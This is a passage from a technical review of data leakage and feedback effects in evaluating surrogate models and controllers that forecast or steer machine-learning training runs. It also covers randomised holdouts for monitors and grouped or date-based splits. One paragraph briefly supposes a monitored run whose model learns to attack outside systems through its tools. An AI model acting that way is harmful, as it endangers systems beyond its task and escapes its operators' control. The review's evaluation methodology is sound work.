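| 3.2 | 0.636 | 0.535 | 16% |
| 7.4 | 0.627 | 0.484 | 23% |
| 16.5 | 0.647 | 0.388 | 40% |
| 57.4 | 0.658 | 0.219 | 67% |

Increasing model size beyond 7.4 million parameters greatly improved results under the random split but did not improve them on new ships. A team that chose by the random split would pick the largest model and expect a third of the error it would actually get. The result for the largest model comes from a single seed, but the trend across the other four sizes used three seeds each. A much smaller model of a different design, with 0.43 million parameters, gained only 2% from the random split.

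These splits also differ in their test sets and in how much of each ship's track the model sees. To isolate the effect of familiar ships, Raisi and Nazarzehi Had kept the test set fixed and replaced some training windows with earlier windows from the test ships, none of which shared a report with a test window. The error of the 7.4-million-parameter model fell from 2.11 to 1.82 km, or about 14%. A quarter of the available history was enough for most of this gain. Windows from the test ships' other voyages lowered the error by about 11%. Removing the same number of clean windows without replacing them raised the error slightly, so the gain did not come from a change in the amount of data.

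The model had therefore learned something about how particular ships behave, beyond copying the stretch of track in the test. Part of the gap between this 14% and the 23% from the random split may come from overlapping windows. The training windows span six hours and start an hour apart, so a random split can put pieces of the test track into the training data.

The main pattern held on a second dataset from the US Gulf coast. Sharing ships between the training and test sets lowered TrAISformer's error by 24.5%, while the small model did 3% worse. The US comparison uses errors in raw kilometres, so differences between the test sets could account for some of both figures.

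### Shared samples and familiar patients

*Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) more directly separates the effect of overlapping samples from the effect of training and testing on the same person. It uses recordings of the forces under the feet of 165 people, some with Parkinson's disease, as they walked. The models take 1.28 seconds of data and forecast a 0.32-second stretch that begins 0.16 seconds later. Subramanian compared three splits. The first assigns windows at random. The second allows parts of the same recording in both the training and test data but keeps them apart so that they share no samples. The third holds out all the recordings from each person in the test set. The errors below are squared errors divided by the variance of the training data.

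| Model | Random windows | Same recording, no shared samples | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU (a network that reads a sequence step by step) | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.196 |
| Transformer | 0.144 | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Simple feed-forward network | 0.146 | 0.157 | 0.176 |
| Ridge regression | 0.217 | 0.225 | 0.246 |
| Repeating the last observed value | 2.922 | 2.921 | 2.932 |

Repeating the last value involves no learning, and its error hardly changes across the three test sets, which suggests that they are about equally hard. For the models that learn, removing samples shared between the training and test sets closes 23% to 49% of the error gap between random windows and new patients. Removing duplicates, or leaving a buffer between training and test segments of the same recording, would therefore fix less than half of the problem here.

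The split also changes which model looks best. The GRU has the lowest error when windows are split at random, but the highest error of the three neural networks when tested on new patients.

Some of the remaining gap could come from training on the same recording rather than the same patient. For 54 people with at least two recordings, Subramanian held out the test recording but trained on another from the same person. The GRU's error was 0.156, compared with 0.218 when all of the person's recordings were held out. The other learned models improved by about 0.025 each, and repeating the last value did slightly worse. Training on one recording of a person therefore seems to help predict another. The cause could be the person's body, their way of walking or the way researchers recorded them, and these can't be separated with the available data. Subramanian did not preregister the hypotheses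 and ran these comparisons with one seed.

Subramanian also tested whether the models' internal representations reveal who a patient is. For the GRU, the nearest match from a different recording belonged to the same patient 21% of the time, against about 0.9% by chance, but a test that counted each participant once did not confirm the effect. Repeating the last value produced matches 14% of the time, with almost no inflation of its score. So for leakage to inflate a score, the data must identify a group and the predictor must be able to learn what usually happens in that group.

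### Test cases that training already contains

Keeping groups whole doesn't help if different groups contain the same cases. Companies log the steps of routine processes, such as handling a support ticket, and researchers train models to predict the next step from the steps so far (the prefix). Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2023) examined five commonly used logs in *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction*. They put 80% of the completed processes in the training set and 20% in the test set, keeping each process whole. More than 80% of the test prefixes still appeared in the training data, with the same steps in the same order. In two of the logs, the share was close to 100%.

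Abb and colleagues then built a predictor that looks up the prefix and returns the step that most often followed it in training. If the prefix didn't appear in training, it uses only the last step. On the two logs with almost complete overlap, this lookup table was as accurate as a modern neural network, and on the others its accuracy was within a few percentage points of the network's. Identical prefixes sometimes continue in different ways, so neither predictor could reach 100%. A predictor that sees only the order of the steps can't do better than always choosing the most common continuation.

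This study has no clean version for comparison, so it does not measure inflation. The reported accuracy may be right for future tickets if they repeat the past as closely as the test tickets did. Splitting by date also left more than 80% of the prefixes shared, which suggests that the repetition is a real feature of these processes. But with so much repetition, the score is little evidence that a model can handle a sequence of steps it has not seen, and it gives almost no reason to prefer a neural network to a lookup table.

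### Leaks that matter and leaks that barely do

Roth compared many types of leakage on 2,047 datasets for yes-or-no prediction. Each experiment compared a clean version of a procedure with a leaky version that differed in one step. The outcome was the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Leak | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling or principal components fitted on all data | 0.001 or less |
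| Stopping training when the test score is best | +0.008 |
| Replacing each category by its average outcome, test cases included | +0.021 |
| Ignoring time order, in 14 datasets with real timestamps | +0.023 |
| Reporting the best of ten model versions on the test data | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten seeds | +0.045 |

Fitting the scaling on training data alone is good advice, but ignoring it made almost no difference in these experiments. Leaks that use the test outcomes did much more harm. Copying test rows into the training data also inflated scores, especially for models that can memorise individual cases. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods were the most affected, and logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, the least.

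These averages come from datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows, and many collections of training runs are smaller. In a separate experiment, Roth cut datasets to different sizes. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised the AUC by 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.105 with 100 and 0.005 with 10,000. Leaky scaling added only 0.005 even with 50 rows. Selecting features before the split also had a larger effect when there were fewer rows relative to features. It added 0.001 on average when there were fewer features than rows, 0.018 when there was more than one feature for every ten rows, and up to 0.10 when the two numbers were about equal. Telemetry from a few dozen runs can easily have more features than runs.

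Part of the +0.040 for the ten model versions is the real benefit of choosing a better model, because the clean procedure picks one at random. Roth estimates that about 90% of the effect is chance at the median dataset size, but only 10% at 10,000 rows. For the best of ten seeds, a second experiment with random forests gave +0.016 instead of +0.045. Roth also develops software that prevents these leaks and has not yet released the raw results. The data are mostly independent rows, and only one dataset was used to test the effect of dividing a group between training and test sets, where the AUC rose by 0.01. The ranking of leaks therefore does not cover this problem, which is the main one with training runs.

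Raisi and Nazarzehi Had found two more leaks without a measurable effect. One model used a map of common shipping routes. Building the map from all ships instead of only the training ships changed the error by 0.6% or less, raising it at one level of map detail and lowering it at another. Most ships in these waters follow the same few lanes, so the test ships added little to the map. Another model took the positions of nearby ships as input, and 73% of the nearby ships in its test windows were training ships. Removing this overlap did not raise the error, probably because the model hardly used those positions. It did as well without the component that processed them.

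A leak in the scoring had a much larger effect. The published evaluation of TrAISformer draws 16 forecasts for each ship and keeps the one closest to the true position. This more than halves the one-hour error, from 2.23 to 1.05 km. It also reduces the error of the constant-speed rule, with random noise added, from 3.56 to 2.21 km, although that rule has learned nothing about how ships move. Scoring only the closest of several forecasts of a training run would lower the measured error in the same way.

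### How far the results carry over to training runs

None of these percentages can be applied directly to training runs, but the conditions behind them are relevant. Inflation was large when groups differed in lasting ways and the model was flexible enough to learn those differences. Sweeps can use different text, tokenizers and loss scales, so runs from different sweeps often differ in more lasting ways than flights of one drone, which obeys the same physics every time.

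The closest comparison for training runs fits this expectation. The skill scores that Zhao and colleagues report for NCPL correspond to an error of 0.21 times the baseline's when other runs from the test run's sweep are included in training, and 0.72 times when they are not. Related runs cut the apparent error by 71%, slightly more than familiar ships did for the largest TrAISformer. Removing a sweep may also have made the training pool smaller, so sharing a sweep may not explain the whole difference. NCPL is also unusually exposed to this kind of leakage because it predicts from a run's settings. If a predictor is given a fifth of the loss curve, it already has information about the run's loss level, so related runs improve its predictions less.

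The number of parameters is a poor guide to the risk from leakage. The ship models trained on about 46,000 windows, but a surrogate may have only a few hundred past runs to train on, and a decision tree or nearest-neighbour method can memorise all of them. These methods are natural choices for tables of run settings and telemetry, and they gained the most from copied rows in Roth's experiments.

A score that is free of leakage for one claim can still be badly wrong for a broader one. When Raisi and Nazarzehi Had tested TrAISformer on waters to the west of its training area, its one-hour error rose from 2.23 to 14.98 km. TrAISformer represents longitude as a set of fixed cells, and almost none of the cells in the test data had occurred in training. The small model, which represents position relative to the ship's last location, had a smaller increase in error, from 2.81 to 5.87 km. A surrogate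 that relies on absolute loss values could fail similarly on a project with a different loss scale, even if its developers had never split a sweep between training and test data.

Small studies of training runs will often fail to detect moderate inflation. Twenty-six flights were too few to distinguish a 12% effect from zero, even though the audit included 1,300 rollouts for each of 40 networks. Zhao and colleagues tested run selection on only ten pretraining sweeps, and *K2-Horizon* covers only six models. Even if a comparison with so few independent groups finds no significant difference between a random split and a grouped one, the random split may still inflate the score by 10 or 20%.

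## What changes when the surrogate is used to steer training?

A surrogate that steers training affects the runs it predicts, unlike the forecasts in the experiments on drones, ships and patients. It predicts how the run will go under each available action, such as lowering the learning rate, returning to an earlier checkpoint or stopping. A controller picks the action with the best predicted outcome, the run continues under the new settings, and the software logs what happens. Later, someone refits the surrogate to the old and new logs together, and the loop starts again.

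When a controller uses the surrogate to steer training, an ordinary test set can misstate the surrogate's accuracy even if it shares no runs, configurations or sweeps with the training data, because it measures accuracy under the old way of choosing actions. The controller's actions can take runs into conditions the surrogate has never seen. The controller also tends to select actions whose benefit the surrogate overstates. Logs from the controlled runs then become part of the surrogate's next training set.

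### Runs that leave the fitted data

The best experiments on steering with a surrogate come from fluid mechanics, where researchers can check a controller in a full simulation. Plotzki and Peitz (2026), in *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, studied a layer of fluid heated from below, in which warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks in rotating cells. Their controller adjusts twelve heaters to reduce the heat this motion carries. The Nusselt number measures heat transfer and is 1 when heat moves by conduction alone and about 4 in this fluid without control.

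Plotzki and Peitz trained two surrogates of the same design. They trained one on 3,300 simulated episodes in which the heaters followed random actions. They trained the other, which they call policy-aware, alongside a controller and kept adding full simulations of that controller's actions to the data. They then trained new controllers on each surrogate and tested them in 20 full simulations that started from states reserved for testing.

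| Where the controller trained | Nusselt number in the full simulation |
|---|---|
| Surrogate fitted to random actions | 3.31 |
| Policy-aware surrogate | 2.97 |
| Full simulation | 2.74 |
| No control | 4.00 |

Training with the random-action surrogate therefore gave a little over half the improvement of training in the full simulation, and training with the policy-aware surrogate gave about four fifths. Good controllers merge the fluid's four cells into two larger ones, which carry less heat. Random actions rarely produce this state, so the random-action surrogate could not predict it, and its controller stopped improving. Testing on other random-action episodes would not have exposed the problem, because they would contain hardly any two-cell states. A surrogate of training runs would have the same weakness if all its past runs followed preset learning-rate schedules and a controller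 then cut the rate tenfold halfway through a run.

The policy-aware surrogate, trained on data from the controller's own actions, was less accurate in the four-cell state where every episode begins, probably because it had overfitted to the actions of a trained controller, and controllers learned more slowly on it at first. After finishing their training in the full simulation, both controllers matched the one trained there throughout (2.73 and 2.75). Plotzki and Peitz report one value for each condition, with no spread over repeated trainings, so the exact size of the gap between the surrogates is uncertain.

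### Actions whose benefit the surrogate overstates

A controller that picks the action with the most favourable predicted outcome tends to pick actions for which the prediction is too optimistic, just as the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The surrogate's error on the chosen actions can therefore be large even when its average error on a test set is small.

Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, tested surrogates on something closer to what a controller uses. Their controllers act on simulated flows, for example by rotating cylinders in a stream to reduce drag. They learn from the action gradient, which is the change in the objective for a small change in each action. To measure the true gradient, Kong and Fresca ran the full simulation twice from the same state x, with one component of the action a nudged up and then down by a small amount ε:

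gᵢ = [J(x, a + εeᵢ) − J(x, a − εeᵢ)] / 2ε

J is the objective, where lower is better, and eᵢ selects component i of the action. They compared this with the surrogate's gradient on states left out of fitting. To pass, a surrogate had to meet three thresholds fixed before each audit: an overall correlation of at least 0.70, the right sign in at least 70% of cases, and a median correlation per actuator of at least 0.50.

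The splitting rule keeps all samples from one state, including both nudged simulations, on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the surrogate could be trained on the response to the upward nudge and tested on the response to the downward nudge, which is nearly its mirror image.

In a flow past three cylinders, one surrogate predicted the objective on held-out data with a correlation of 0.9996. Its action gradient had a correlation of only 0.459 with the true one, so it failed the audit. To test whether this mattered, Kong and Fresca built a simple controller from this surrogate and another from a replacement that had passed. In the full simulation, the first controller made the objective 18% worse than no control, and the second made it 16% better.

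The replacement's first audit broke the splitting rule because Kong and Fresca split the data by individual gradient measurement instead of by state. As a result, 38 of the 55 held-out states were also in the fitting data. They reported this and repeated the audit on 16 new states. The overall correlation fell only from 0.938 to 0.936, but the median correlation per actuator fell from 0.91 to 0.64. The second audit was smaller, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of leakage.

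Even a surrogate that passes a test on held-out data can produce a bad controller. For a single rotating cylinder, the surrogate's gradient had a correlation of 0.996 with the true gradient on eight held-out states. A controller optimised freely through that surrogate still ended 0.52% worse than no control, because the optimisation moved to rotation timings that the measured gradient did not support. Kong and Fresca avoided this by fitting a simple control rule to the audited gradient and starting the controller from that rule. They penalised the controller for departing from the rule, and gradually removed the penalty. The resulting controller improved the objective by 3.3%, while the simple rule alone improved it by 3.8%.

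Passing an audit is also weak evidence that a surrogate is accurate for actions far from those the audit covers. In a chaotic system, a surrogate passed around a fixed reference action. Around the actions taken by two controllers trained with that surrogate, the correlations were only 0.05 and −0.02, and the controllers' costs were more than six times that of a controller trained directly in the simulation. Yet a controller carried over from a different setting failed the same audit and did nearly as well as the directly trained one once Kong and Fresca had filtered the noise from its sensors. They could not explain why it worked. An audit can therefore help screen out bad surrogates, but the controller still has to be run to find out how well it performs.

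Engineers could audit a surrogate of training in the same way. They would branch from a saved checkpoint with a slightly higher and a slightly lower learning rate, then compare the difference in later loss with the difference the surrogate predicted. Testing three settings this way from 10 checkpoints, with 1,000 steps per branch, takes 2 × 10 × 3 × 1,000 = 60,000 training steps. Chance differences between branches could hide the effect of a small change, so the audit might need larger changes or several seeds per branch.

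### Controlled runs as training data

Refitting the surrogate on logs from runs it has steered creates a problem well known in medical statistics. When doctors successfully treat the patients a risk score marks as high-risk, a new score fitted to the resulting records underestimates those patients' risk without treatment. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed the effects of repeating this cycle in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*.

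In an invented example, half of the runs with a certain configuration diverge if left alone, and halving the learning rate reduces this to 10%. The team halves the learning rate whenever the surrogate predicts a divergence risk above 30%. The first surrogate correctly predicts 50%, so the team intervenes and 10% of the runs diverge. A surrogate refitted to these logs alone, with no record of the interventions, predicts 10%. The team therefore leaves the next runs alone, and half of them diverge. A surrogate refitted to those runs predicts 50% again, and the cycle repeats.

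When the strength of the intervention varies smoothly with the score, the predictions can settle instead. Liley and colleagues give conditions for both outcomes and argue that neither is desirable. For example, a prediction that settles at 30% would describe the risk under a partial intervention that the prediction itself had prompted. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can appear to perform worse after an update, which might lead a team to reject it.

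Training logs can be more complete than medical records because software can record every intervention, and the surrogate can take each one as an input. But if the controller always lowers the learning rate in a certain situation, the logs contain no run that kept the old rate there, and more logs from the same controller won't add one.

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models*, Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026) give a small example of controller logs becoming training data. They trained a controller for a simulated call centre, fitted a surrogate to 200 simulations run with that controller, and used the surrogate to train a new controller. With the same goal, the new controller needed fewer than 5 further runs of the call-centre simulation, compared with about 80 without the surrogate. With a changed goal, it needed 55 instead of 130. This proportionally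 smaller reduction may be due to gaps in the old controller's logs, although they did not test this.

The most direct remedy is to choose some cases at random and not act on the model's predictions for them. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose withholding the risk score from a random subset of patients, who receive the usual care, and fitting the next score to them. Unlike a frozen holdout, this subset supplies training data. It must be large enough to fit a good score but no larger, since its members lose the benefit of the current one. Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total benefit lost can be made to grow only in proportion to N^(2/3) for N patients. With a thousand times as many patients, the total loss is then a hundred times as large, and the loss per patient is a tenth as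 large. Few teams train enough runs to benefit from that scaling, so their loss per run will be comparatively high.

### Runs that the monitor stops

A run that is stopped early has no final outcome to log. In *LLMZero* (2026), for example, a language model looks at plots comparing the current run with the best one so far and decides whether to stop the current run. Nobody learns whether a stopped run would have recovered unless someone lets it finish.

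Suppose a team starts 100 runs, of which 20 would fail if left alone. At the 20% mark, the monitor stops 25 runs, of which 15 would have failed. The team then sees 5 failures among the 75 remaining runs, or 6.7%. It cannot see that the other 10 stopped runs were false alarms.

A monitor can also lower the failure rate among surviving runs by stopping too many runs. If it stopped 60 of 100 runs, including 19 of the 20 bad ones, only one of the 40 survivors would fail, a rate of 2.5%, but the monitor would have stopped 41 healthy runs.

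Counting every stopped run as a failure is no better, because it makes every alarm correct by definition. A surrogate refitted to such labels would learn to repeat the previous surrogate's alarms.

The team can recover the missing information by letting a random fifth of the flagged runs continue. Each of these five runs then stands for five flagged runs. In general, if run i has probability pᵢ of being allowed to finish, and fᵢ is 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, the estimate is

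estimated failures = sum of fᵢ / pᵢ over all finished runs

Here pᵢ is 1 for runs without an alarm and 1/5 for flagged runs. On average, three of the five continued runs fail, which gives 5 + 3 × 5 = 20 failures. The table uses this average.

| Treatment of the 25 flagged runs | Estimated failure rate | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 6.7% | Unknown | Unknown |
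| Count them all as failures | 30% | 100% | 83% |
| Let five continue, each weighted by five | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| True values | 20% | 60% | 75% |

A single batch gives a rough estimate. If the team picks exactly five of the 25 at random, the estimated number of failures has a standard deviation of 5. About one time in 18, all five will fail and the monitor will seem to have raised no false alarms. Pooling ten such batches reduces the standard deviation to about 1.6 failures per batch. The team can apply the same weights when it refits the surrogate.

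The five continued runs use a moderate amount of compute in this example. Each uses the remaining 80% of its budget, so together they use as much as four full runs. On average, two of them produce a usable model. The other three waste the equivalent of 2.4 full runs, compared with the 20 that the team would save by stopping every flagged run.

The team must choose at random which flagged runs to continue. An engineer would tend to pick the most promising ones, and their outcomes would make the monitor look worse than it is. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly warn against refitting on patients who received a score but no treatment. A monitor that only stops runs has one advantage over a medical score, which is that runs without an alarm already proceed untouched, so the team needs to randomise only the flagged ones.

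Some flagged runs should never continue, such as one that threatens to damage equipment or one whose model is learning to attack outside systems through its tools. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout can be the ethical choice because it confines the harm from poor predictions to a small group. That argument fails if the harm could spread beyond the run. For such runs pᵢ is zero, and weighting cannot make up for the missing outcomes. The team might continue a copy in a sealed environment without tools, but the copy might behave differently there. Without such a copy, the team can honestly report the monitor's false-alarm rate only for the kinds of run it was willing to continue.

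Old logs can replace new experiments when the surrogate only decides which runs to stop. When Zhao and colleagues replayed ten sweeps and kept only the most promising run of each, they knew how the rejected runs ended because all of them had finished. Old logs are not enough to test a controller that changes the learning rate in the middle of a run, because they contain no version of that run with the change.

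### A language model as controller

Rao and Advani (2026), in *AI Training Manager*, tested interventions on live runs. Their controller is a general-purpose language model, GPT-5.4, and does not use a surrogate fitted to past runs. At regular intervals it receives telemetry, the current settings, and a record of its earlier interventions and what followed. It can change certain settings within fixed limits, and separate software rejects any change outside them.

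Rao and Advani deliberately created three kinds of bad run and compared each with and without the Manager, using three seeds per condition. In one, a small language model trained on 2,000 stories instead of 20,000 and overfitted. In the other two, a simulated robot arm was trained to reach a target without a collision, but the settings were too aggressive in one and too cautious in the other.

| Deliberate fault | Measure | Without the Manager | With the Manager | Healthy settings |
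|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.971 | 0.900 | 0.663 |
| Too aggressive | Safe success rate | 0.121 | 0.764 | 0.695 |
| Too cautious | Safe success rate | 0.413 | 0.705 | 0.695 |

These are large effects on real outcomes, and several parts of the design guard against leakage. For the robot arm, the final evaluation used new random seeds whose results the Manager never saw. Each run had its own Manager, with no shared history. The Manager could change the training reward but not the definition of success.

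The instructions include general guidance on interpreting training behaviour, but Rao and Advani do not say how they developed it or on which runs. If they revised the wording until the Manager fixed these faults, the faults served as development data, and the results would overstate how well it handles new ones. The same instructions worked for both robot faults, which need partly opposite remedies, so they were not narrowly tuned to one fault, though they could still have been tuned to the pair. Rao and Advani have published the prompts, but readers can't tell from the final wording which failures, if any, influenced it.

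The choice of settings also favours the Manager. For the robot arm, Rao and Advani deliberately chose bad values for nine settings, and the Manager changed seven of them, so its permitted actions included much of the remedy from the start. They acknowledge that it cannot fix a fault if the remedy is not among those actions. They also note that ordinary early stopping could have limited the overfitting, and they don't claim to beat specialised methods.

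The biggest gap is that no condition had the Manager steer a healthy run. Its false alarms might be harmless, or they might spoil runs that would have gone well. In one additional run, where it had no record of its earlier interventions, the Manager changed something at all 24 opportunities. Most real runs don't begin with a deliberate fault, so the effect of false alarms on healthy runs matters at least as much as the size of the improvement on faulty ones.

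### Testing control with fresh runs

Accurate predictions cannot show that control works, even when a controller is predicting the effects of its own actions. In the robot experiments, 64 of the Manager's 86 stated expectations came fully true, but the run might have improved without the intervention. To test control, the team should fix the surrogate, the thresholds and any prompts, then start new runs with and without the controller. The team should assign runs to the two groups at random, with the same mix of configurations in each, including healthy ones. The results should include stopped runs and the computing time that the controller used or saved.

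Some controllers keep learning during the experiment, which makes it hard to separate development from testing. In *Interactive Training 2* (2026), a language-model agent steers a series of fresh training runs on a task, after one reference run without the agent. Before each new run, it reads the scores and lessons from up to ten earlier ones. A rising score may show that the agent is learning about this task, but the best score in the series is a development result. To test whether the lessons help on other tasks, someone would have to freeze them and use them on a new task.

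Pairing each controlled run with an uncontrolled one makes the comparison more precise. In their three flow problems, Kong and Fresca started most controlled simulations from the same state as an uncontrolled one, so differences between starting states largely cancelled out. In training, a team can branch a run when the alarm goes off, intervene in one branch and leave the other unchanged. Each pair counts as one independent case, however many checkpoints it yields.

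The test should also repeat each step that could change the result, including fitting the surrogate and training the controllers used for comparison. Eight of Kong and Fresca's controllers for a turbulent flow gave nearly identical results, but all eight used the same surrogate. When Kong and Fresca refitted the surrogate for the single cylinder three times, the timing of the resulting control rule varied by about 20 degrees, enough to change its benefit by nearly a quarter. That rule's average improvement was 3.8%, compared with 0.2% for controllers trained directly in the simulation. However, there were only three of those controllers and their results varied widely, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −6 to +13 percentage points.

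## At what level should runs be separated, and in what order should the work be done?

Every split between training and test data has a split unit, the smallest group of data that stays whole on one side. The right unit depends on what a team claims its surrogate can forecast. All the runs of a test configuration belong in the test set if the claim is about new configurations, and whole sweeps belong there if it is about new sweeps. Baygin and colleagues distinguish the choice of unit from the shape of the split, such as a single holdout or several rotating folds, and even a simple holdout can be sound if its unit is right.

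### From the claim to the split unit

In the table, a base model is an already trained model from which other runs start, usually for fine-tuning.

| The surrogate will forecast | Keep whole | Training data may include |
|---|---|---|
| The later part of a known run | Everything after a chosen step | Earlier steps of the same run |
| A new seed | The run, with its restarts and branches | Other seeds of the configuration |
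| A new configuration | All seeds of the configuration | Other configurations of the sweep |
| A new sweep | The sweep, with any sweep that shares its checkpoints | Other sweeps on the same data and base models |
| Training on a new dataset | All runs on that dataset | Runs on other datasets |
| Training from a new base model | All runs from that model or its descendants | Runs from unrelated base models |
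| Future runs | All runs that start after a cut-off date | Runs that finished before the date |

Splitting one run into an earlier and a later part also requires a gap between them. Suppose a surrogate forecasts the loss 1,000 steps ahead. A training example from 500 steps before the cut has as its answer the loss 500 steps after the cut, which is test data. The team therefore has to drop all training examples from the last 1,000 steps before the cut. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leakage, notes that time-ordered splits sometimes need such a gap.

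The level at which runs are separated can change which method looks best. Zhao and colleagues tested the predictor that averages the five past runs with the most similar early curves. With the test run's sweep in the training data, its skill was 0.85, compared with 0.62 for a good curve-fitting method that uses no past runs. Its skill fell to 0.57 with the sweep held out, and to 0.38 with the test run's whole source held out (roughly, one organisation's runs of one kind).

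A stricter split doesn't always lower the score. NCPL's skill was 0.28 with the sweep held out and 0.46 with the whole source held out. For three of the five groups of test runs, both splits left the same training data, so Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the difference to chance variation between two trainings of the same predictor. When they averaged the errors in those groups, the scores became 0.37 and 0.39. So 0.28 is probably too low, but 0.37 is still far below NCPL's 0.79 with related runs.

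### Twenty-four runs and two base models

Suppose a team fine-tunes 2 base models on 3 datasets with 4 seeds each, all in one sweep. This gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 runs, but only 6 configurations, 3 datasets and 2 base models. The table shows what remains for each claim if the team holds out one unit at a time.

| Claim about | Units | Test runs in each unit | Training runs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new seed | 24 | 1 | 23 |
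| A new configuration | 6 | 4 | 20 |
| A new dataset | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| A new base model | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| A new sweep | 1 | 24 | 0 |

These runs cannot support any claim about new sweeps. For a claim about a new dataset and a new base model together, the training runs must share neither the dataset nor the base model with the test runs. If the team tests on the 4 runs of one dataset and base model pair, only 8 runs qualify for training, and the other 12 go unused.

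With so few units, beating the baseline on every one is also unconvincing. Suppose the surrogate is no better than a simple baseline and has an even chance of beating it on each unit. If the results were independent, it would win on all six configurations one time in 64, on all three datasets one time in 8, and on both base models one time in 4. But the tests share training runs, so their results tend to agree, and winning on every unit by chance is probably more common than these odds suggest.

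Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for how much independent evidence N related records contain:

effective number ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of records per unit, and ρ is the correlation between records of the same unit. If seeds have little effect, ρ might be 0.9 for the four runs of a configuration. The 24 runs then count as 24/3.7, or about 6.5, independent runs. Because ρ is rarely known precisely, Baygin and colleagues recommend using the number of units as the main measure of sample size.

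### Building the groups

With more than a few dozen runs, nobody can sort out the relationships by hand, because one run can belong to a sweep, resume from an older run and serve as the parent of a third. Biologists have the same problem with families of related molecules. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, treat it as a graph problem, and the method carries over to training runs:

1. Treat each run as a point.
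2. Draw a link between two runs if they share a checkpoint, a configuration or a sweep.
3. Start from any run and collect every run it links to, then every run those link to, until there are no more to add. The result is a connected component. Repeat with the remaining runs.
4. Assign each component whole to the training or test data, at random and without looking at outcomes.

Suppose runs A and B belong to one sweep. An engineer resumes from a checkpoint of B with new settings, which produces run C, and then builds a second sweep around C that includes run D. A and D are not directly related, but A must stay with B, B with C, and C with D, so all four belong on the same side of the train-test split.

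The links in step 2 suit a claim that the surrogate works on new sweeps. If the claim is about new configurations, the team omits the link between runs of the same sweep. If it is about new datasets, the team adds a link between runs on the same data. When hundreds of fine-tuning runs start from the same public model, counting its weights as a shared checkpoint puts all of them in one component. The team should therefore link runs by base model only if it claims that the surrogate works for new base models.

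Records of sweeps and parents are often incomplete, so researchers have to infer some links from runs' names or settings. Zhao and colleagues replace every number in a run's name with a placeholder and treat runs with the same resulting name as one sweep family. For example, "width768-lr0.4" and "width1280-lr1.6" both become "width#-lr#". Grouping one project's sweeps more coarsely lowered the skill of the nearest-curve predictor only from 0.57 to 0.55, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact rule.

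A team can also link runs that are merely similar. Lavertu and colleagues linked peptides (short chains of amino acids) that shared at least 50% of their sequence, in a set of 11,059, and predicted how well each one stops bacteria from growing. A small neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.664 with the measurements under a random split and 0.505 under a split that kept linked peptides together. A linear model went from 0.599 to 0.516, so the network lost its advantage. Neither model was tested on newly discovered peptides, so the experiment doesn't show that the lower figures are more accurate. The two splits also have different test sets. But within one random split, the network's correlation was 0.729 for test peptides with a very close relative in the training data and 0.498 for those without a close one.

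### When one group holds most of the runs

A single component sometimes contains most of the data. This is likely when similar runs are linked and the runs densely cover a range of settings, as in the thousands of runs that Naik and colleagues trained while varying only four settings. Each run is linked to a near neighbour, which is linked to another, until the chain includes all the runs.

Lavertu and colleagues handle this by dividing the component into communities, clusters with many internal links and few external ones. They assign each whole community to one side of the split, then delete any training sample that still has a link to a test sample. In the peptide experiment, the training, validation and test sets together averaged about 8,870 samples, so roughly a fifth of the data was lost. For a dense grid of settings, a team could similarly hold out a whole range of learning rates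 and discard the training runs just outside it.

Deleting the training runs that are linked to test runs works for chains of loosely related runs, but not for a single large sweep. Every run in a sweep is linked to every other, so this would delete all of that sweep's training runs.

Holding out the dominant sweep for testing can leave almost no runs to train on. When Zhao and colleagues held out the sweep that dominated one group of fine-tuning runs, only two runs remained for training. Two simple predictors fitted to those runs had an average error of 0.214, compared with 0.097 for repeating the last observed loss. This result is weak evidence of how well either predictor would work with enough past runs.

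It is usually better to put the dominant sweep in the training data and test on the smaller ones, if there are enough of them and they resemble the runs the team cares about. The team should average the score over sweeps instead of runs, so the largest test sweep doesn't dominate the result. If only one or two small sweeps remain, the team can either narrow its claim to new configurations of the dominant sweep or train new runs for the test.

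### Splitting by date

People who watch runs in progress want forecasts of future runs, and a split by date comes closest to that use. Keeping groups such as sweeps whole is not enough, because assigning them at random can train the surrogate on June's runs and test it on May's. If the team adopted a better optimizer in between, the surrogate is tested on older runs after learning from runs that used the new optimizer. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) criticises the same practice in forecasts of how content spreads through a network, where researchers commonly keep each spreading event whole but ignore when it happened. In a toy example in the paper, splitting by date changed the conclusion.

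Runs still in progress at the cut-off date are awkward to assign to training or test data. Researchers who predict the course of business processes, such as insurance claims, have handled the same problem in several ways. Verenich, Dumas and colleagues (2018), in *Survey and cross-benchmark comparison of remaining time prediction methods*, order cases by start date, train on the first 80% and test on the rest. They say that cases still open at the cut-off should strictly be in neither set, but they keep them in training to avoid losing too much data. *Temporal Stability in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2017) also keeps such cases for training but discards any of their events that fall in the test period, because one of its features counts how many cases are open at once. Ali, Dumas and Milani (2025), in *How Will My Business Process Unfold?*, train only on cases that finished by the cut-off.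 They put open cases in the test set, truncate them at the cut-off, and predict the rest of each case.

For training runs, the rule used by Ali and colleagues is the safest of the three. Nobody knows the final loss of a run that is still in progress on the cut-off date, so training a surrogate on that loss leaks information from the future. Deleting the run's later telemetry does not prevent this if the final loss remains as the training target.

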